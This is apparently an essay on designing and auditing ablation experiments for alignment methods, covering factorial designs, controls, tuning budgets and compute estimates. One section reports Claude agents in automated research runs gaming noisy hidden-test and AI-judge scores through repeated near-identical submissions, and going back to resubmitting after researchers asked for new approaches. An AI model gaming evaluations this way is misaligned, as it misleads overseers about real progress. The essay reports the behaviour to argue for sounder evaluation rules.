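The interaction can't be distinguished from zero with these runs. An 80% chance of detecting a 2-point interaction would require about 32 seeds per cell, or 128 runs. Detecting a 2-point credit would require only about eight seeds per cell.

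Even with five seeds, the data clearly gets more credit than the objective. The difference between the two credits is the score with only the new data minus the score with only the new objective, or 68 − 61. Papers usually leave out these two combinations, and running them is the smallest experiment that would show which change mattered more.

Researchers can reduce the noise by giving runs with the same seed the same examples in the same order, so that random variation shared by all four cells cancels out. They should also check that different seeds produce different runs, because a software bug made some of Li's runs identical.

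### Designs with more than two parts

The number of combinations grows quickly. Five parts with two versions each give 32 combinations. Three parts with three versions each give 27, which is the size of the full design that *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes.

A fractional factorial design runs a balanced selection of the combinations instead. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used one to test five changes to the architecture and training of a small language model, running 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each. One of the changes, a gate on the attention layers, lowered the model's loss by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline. Averaged over the 16 combinations, it raised the loss by 0.0018, which is within the margin of error of 0.0043. Testing the gate only on the baseline would have made it look more useful than it was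 on average.

Running only half of the combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, a problem called aliasing. In Sengupta's design, the gate's average effect is mixed with the joint effect of the other four changes, and extra seeds cannot separate them. Anyone using such a design has to assume that effects involving three or more changes are small.

Repeating the runs was still worthwhile. With only the first seed, Sengupta had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects, which implied a standard deviation of about 0.020 between runs. The repeats gave 0.0036. Only three of the five changes stood out from the noise under the first estimate, but a fourth change and six interactions also did under the lower one.

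The same design would suit an alignment method with five factors, such as the objective, data, template, preprocessing and model size.

An incomplete design can leave the main question open. In Li's experiments, SimPO ranked last at 3B and first at 7B, but the 7B models also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, instead of full fine-tuning. To find out which difference caused the reversal, Li set up a 2×2 comparison of model size and training type. At 3B, the two types of training gave similar results, including 6.90% for SimPO under both, so Li attributes the reversal to size. But full fine-tuning at 7B was too expensive. Without that result, Li can't show whether the effect of LoRA depends on model size, so LoRA might still affect the ranking at 7B, as Li partly acknowledges.

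### A checklist of controls

Each control below guards against a particular mistake.

| Step | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Run the old objective on the new data | Crediting the loss for better examples |
| Run the new objective on the old data | Overlooking a loss that works without the new data |
| Train on a random subset of equal size from the same sources | Crediting the selection rule for a change in size or source |
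| Test several templates, the same ones for every method | Mistaking a lucky wording for a better method |
| Shuffle the labels or randomise the rewards | Crediting the labels for something the model could do without them |
| Apply the same preprocessing to every method | Crediting the loss for a subtracted mean |
| Give every method an equal tuning budget | Beating a badly tuned baseline |
| Use several model sizes and families | Generalising from one model's quirks |
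| Correct significance tests for the number of comparisons | Reporting a lucky winner |
| Re-test the chosen method on fresh data and seeds | Counting the luck of selection as a gain |

### Controls for data, templates and labels

*One RL to See Them All* (2025) has a good example of a random-subset control. It tests V-Triune, a reinforcement learning method for models that read both images and text. The control replaced the curated set of 47,700 examples with a random set that had the same number of examples from each source, and kept the starting model, training recipe and budget the same.

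The model trained on the curated set scored higher on nine of ten benchmarks, but by only 0.8 points on average. The differences ranged from −1.6 to +2.9 points, and some may be due to chance, since the comparison includes no measure of variation between runs. Without the control, a reader could easily have credited the curation with most of the model's gain from training.

This control tests only the filtering, because it keeps the mix of sources fixed. The filter's value may also depend on the objective. For reasoning tasks, the developers removed problems that a larger model always or never solved. They trained with GRPO, which gets no training signal from a problem when all the sampled responses receive the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. SFT doesn't have this limitation, so the filter might help it less. Training on both datasets with SFT would test this.

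Templates are best treated as a sample of the wordings a researcher could have used. Suppose one method leads another by 2 points on average, but the lead varies between templates with a standard deviation of 3. With a single template, the worse method would score higher about a quarter of the time. With an average over ten templates, this would happen less than 2% of the time.

Testing without the template is useful too, as Mao and colleagues did with their maths instruction.

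Researchers need to take the same care with other settings when they compare results across papers. Chen and colleagues point out in their work on clipping that one replication of the random-reward experiments limited responses to 1,024 tokens, trained on different problems and used a fifth of the original learning rate. Any of these differences could explain why the results disagreed.

Shuffling the labels removes the information in them but keeps the inputs, template and training procedure. Control tasks do this for probes, and random rewards do it for reinforcement learning. *Checking the Checkers* concludes from the random-reward studies that a benchmark older than the model can make any reward look useful. Testing on new problems, such as the arithmetic that Wu and colleagues generated, avoids this.

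This control needs more than one family of models. *Checking the Checkers* also reports that Llama-3.1-8B, unlike Qwen models of similar size, resisted exploiting flawed rewards even after researchers had primed it to exploit them. A reward that looks safe on one family could therefore fail on another.

Two tests would separate the effect of preprocessing from that of the objective. Applying the same preprocessing to every method shows whether one objective is better than another, and running each method without it shows how much that method relies on it. For CCS, this would mean running both CCS and simpler alternatives with and without mean subtraction.

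### Equal tuning budgets

Mahadik and colleagues found that the best DPO settings for a 4B model beat the worst by 295 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 85% of comparisons. DPO improved on SFT by only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below its SFT starting point. A bad choice of settings can therefore change the result by more than the difference a researcher is trying to measure, so each method needs its own tuning.

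As with preference losses, differences between fine-tuning methods can disappear when each method is tuned separately. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten versions of LoRA on Qwen3, trying learning rates across three orders of magnitude for each. At their best rates, all ten were within 0.84% of one another in accuracy.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), a study of algorithms for control tasks, found that settings caused more variation than seeds in 92% of the cases tested, and that a budget of 25 to 50 trials per algorithm was a useful compromise. But on tasks with continuous controls, the ranking of the algorithms took longer to stabilize than their best scores, so it is sensible to compare methods at two budgets and check whether the order changes.

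Giving each method the same number of trials is fair only if each trial takes about the same computing time. A reinforcement learning run can take many times as much as a DPO run, so comparisons between them should also equalise computing time.

Partial runs can reduce the compute these experiments need. Mahadik and colleagues found that the first 20–30% of training gave useful information about which DPO settings would do best. They tested only DPO, so researchers using another loss should complete some of the less promising runs to check that early results still predict final ones.

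If the best setting is at the edge of the range tested, the true optimum may lie outside it. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026), one method's best learning rate on Llama was the highest one tested at all three adapter sizes. The researchers then tried two higher rates, and one of them did better at two of the three sizes. Because they had already seen the test results, they reported these runs separately and left the main comparison unchanged.

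Tuning must also use different data from the final test. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that tuning on the test set instead of validation data changed the ranking of 18 of 40 models.

### Corrected significance tests

Li's stricter significance threshold came from a Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Holm's version is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first failure. With p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, but all three are under Holm.

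A claim that the data mattered more than the objective needs a direct test of that difference, like the one in the last row of the interval table. Showing that both matter does not show which matters more. *YouRA* (2026), a paper on AI research agents, removed each of four components from its system and compared the results on 30 matched combinations of model and task. Every removal caused a significant drop after Holm's correction. But when the researchers compared the sizes of the drops, every corrected p-value was 1.000, so the experiment could not rank the components.

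### Picking the best of many noisy runs

Selecting the highest score can produce an apparent gain where there is no real one. If identical runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 will be about 3.7 points above the true average, and the best of 100 about 5 points above it. In the worked example, either difference would exceed the entire gain credited to the objective.

AI agents exploited noise in their test scores during a set of automated alignment research runs in 2026. Groups of four to six Claude agents submitted their work to a hidden test, and a leaderboard displayed the scores. One agent decided that the differences between its best submissions' scores were mostly noise. It then made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row, because only its highest score counted.

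Agents in another run had to improve a blog post that AI judges scored. The same content received 5.75 on one attempt and 3.0 on another, so the agents kept resubmitting it. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The researchers asked the agents to try something new, but the agents soon went back to resubmitting.

Hiding the test questions did not stop the agents from exploiting noise, because they could use the hidden test as often as they liked. A better rule would be to average repeated scores for each method, then test the chosen method once on fresh data. Human researchers who try many seeds or settings and publish the best result need the same rule, even if they don't intend to exploit noise.

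Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures*, show how much results can change on new test episodes. They had AI agents redesign systems that navigate, answer questions about their surroundings or move objects. One redesign of a navigation system raised its success rate by 4.0 points on the episodes used to search for better designs but lowered it by 9.0 points on new ones. They excluded another apparent improvement because it used information from the evaluator that a real system would not have.

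They then added edits one at a time to the original systems. Of the edits from the failed redesign, taking a vote among three samples lowered success by 7.0 points on its own, while another raised it by 1.0. For a different navigation system, a single edit added 5.7 points on new episodes, about the same as the complete redesign's 5.6. These tests identify the edits most likely to have caused the changes, but they cannot measure how edits interact.

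Another safeguard is to decide in advance which comparison will count. In the sycophancy study, agents had to submit written descriptions of their methods before training, which served a similar purpose.

### A minimum set for each area

The compute estimates below are rough and are given in hours on an H100, a common data-centre chip, for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They assume six operations per parameter for each training token, a standard approximation. Training an 8B reward model on 60,000 pairs of 700-token responses takes about $4 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or three hours at a realistic speed. DPO takes about four hours because it also runs a reference model.

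| Area | Smallest useful set | Rough cost | Cut first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Two losses on the same pairs, with and without mean subtraction; the simpler loss on unpaired statements; a random direction; pairs with an irrelevant word added | Under 5 hours | Larger models |
| Reward models | Two losses on each of three datasets: old, curated, and a random subset of equal size | 200 hours | The new loss on the random subset |
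| Preference losses | The same six combinations, plus SFT on the chosen responses | 300 hours | The new loss on the random subset |
| Reinforcement learning | Correct and random rewards on two model families; SFT on the trained model's responses; the untrained model with its best prompt | 300 hours, before tuning | Model size |
| Steering | Two extraction methods, each with closely matched and loosely matched examples; a random direction | Under 5 hours, plus 11,000 judged responses | Some of the steering strengths |

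For reward models and preference losses, the estimates include 25 tuning trials per combination, each covering a quarter of the training, followed by five full runs. For reinforcement learning, the estimates are based on three seeds and 25 hours per run, although long responses could make each run take several times longer. The steering estimate covers 20 behaviours, 14 strengths and ten test prompts for each of the four combinations.

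Li's study provides a check on these figures, with about 240 runs in 235 GPU-hours, mostly on smaller models. Mahadik and colleagues used about 11,849 GPU-hours to train and evaluate models with one loss because they mapped the settings in detail, which is not necessary for testing whether the data or the objective explains the gains.

In probing, the most important experiment is to train a probe with the simpler loss on unpaired statements, because it would show directly how much the pairs contribute. Researchers should also read the activations at more than one token.

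For steering, the most informative experiment to add is one with closely matched pairs, which *AxBench* did not test. Researchers should give all the vectors the same length at each strength and report results for individual inputs as well as averages.

Benchmark accuracy is not enough to evaluate a reward model. After the main comparison, researchers should train one policy with the old loss on the new data and another with the new loss on the old data.

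When computing time is short, shrinking the model is usually better than leaving out a combination, but a very small model can mislead. When Mahadik and colleagues had two AI judges rank the same DPO settings, the judges' rankings had correlations of at least 0.90 for models of 1.7B and above, but −0.27 at 0.6B. Rankings can also change at larger sizes, as SimPO's did, so a sensible compromise is to run the full design at about 2B and repeat the two most informative combinations at 7B or 8B.

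### AI systems that plan and audit ablations

AI systems could reduce the work these experiments take, and language models can already write strong simple baselines. Planning ablations is harder for them. *AblationBench* gave models a paper's description of its method, asked them to propose ablations, and compared their proposals with the ablations in the paper. In a second task, models had to identify missing ablations that reviewers had requested. The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the ablations on average across the two tasks.

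Ten PhD students also tried the first task, each on one paper. They scored 0.66 on a measure that combines finding the authors' ablations with avoiding irrelevant ones, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. Good ideas that the authors did not have lower the score, but this probably explains little of the gap, because of 105 proposals checked from the model, 58 matched the authors' ablations and only seven others were valuable.

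The models were better at proposing to remove a component than to replace it, and their proposed replacements often just changed a setting. This weakness matters for separating the effect of a loss from that of its data. Training requires some loss, so the experiment has to replace the loss rather than remove it.

In *AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), experts rated ablation plans for a component that the researchers had specified. The best model's plans averaged 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.80 for plans by human experts. An AI judge gave every model an overall score between 4.65 and 4.96, while the experts' averages ranged from 3.28 to 4.11. An automated system that relied on such a judge could easily approve a weak plan.

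Some systems also run the experiments. *AblateCell* (2026) is an agent that reproduces published software for modelling cells, then chooses which components to remove within a fixed number of runs. It counts a component as critical if removing it changes the score by at least 5%. Under that rule, two components that can substitute for each other would both appear unimportant, so a system for alignment methods would also need to remove components in pairs.

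Auditing finished ablations is a separate skill. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents 82 research tasks that tend to be easy for people but difficult for AI agents. In one, the agent must check a draft ablation table against the experiment logs. In another, it must decide whether the results missing from an invented paper favour that paper's claims. The paper reports six of the eight combinations of three components and concludes that the first component matters most. Adding the first component without the second raises accuracy by about 0.18, while adding the second when the first is already present raises it by about 0.12. Both missing runs include the second component without the first, so the paper never tests what the second can do alone.

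Across 20 combinations of model and agent software, agents succeeded 45% of the time at detecting inflated baselines, 45% at auditing a reproduction, and 80% at discovering an interaction. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.7, completed 68.3% of all tasks. In one review task, only one combination detected that the experimental results all ended in the same decimal digits, a strong sign of fabrication.

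Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores probably understate what AI systems can do now. But better planning would not remove the incentive to exploit noise. In the automated runs, a researcher who knew the task well missed some of the agents' attempts to game the score. The system that proposes a method should therefore not control how often it is scored, and an auditor should see every run, not only the best one.

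### What no ablation can settle

In reinforcement learning, changing the reward also changes the responses the model learns from next, so researchers cannot hold the data fixed without changing how the method normally works.

They can store the responses from each run and swap them. Let $Y(o, d)$ be the score after training with objective $o$ on responses $d$, where 0 means old and 1 means new. The total effect then has two parts:

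$$Y(1,d_1) - Y(0,d_0) = \underbrace{Y(1,d_0) - Y(0,d_0)}_{\text{new objective, old responses}} + \underbrace{Y(1,d_1) - Y(1,d_0)}_{\text{change in responses}}$$

This test is informative but artificial. In the middle run, the model learns from responses it would not have written if trained with the new objective throughout, so the test removes something that may be essential to how the objective works. If the score falls, the objective may be weak, or it may need fresh responses. Mao and colleagues' exchange of responses between two versions of a model has the same limitation.

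*The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes a similar problem in teams of AI agents. Deleting one agent changes the input to every agent that reads its messages. The drop in score therefore includes both the loss of the deleted agent's work and the other agents' reaction to unfamiliar input.

The credits also depend on how researchers divide the method into parts. In the worked example, half of the 2-point interaction goes to the objective. Suppose the new data consists of new pairs and a new filter, and the interaction appears only when both are combined with the new objective. If researchers count the pairs and the filter as separate parts, the Shapley rule divides the interaction three ways. The objective's credit falls from 2 points to about 1.7, and the data's total rises from 9 to about 9.3, although the scores are unchanged.

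The gain attributed to the new data also depends on which old dataset it is compared with. If the old dataset had been worse, so that both objectives scored 10 points lower on it, the gain attributed to the data would have been 19 points instead of 9, and the gain attributed to the objective would still have been 2.
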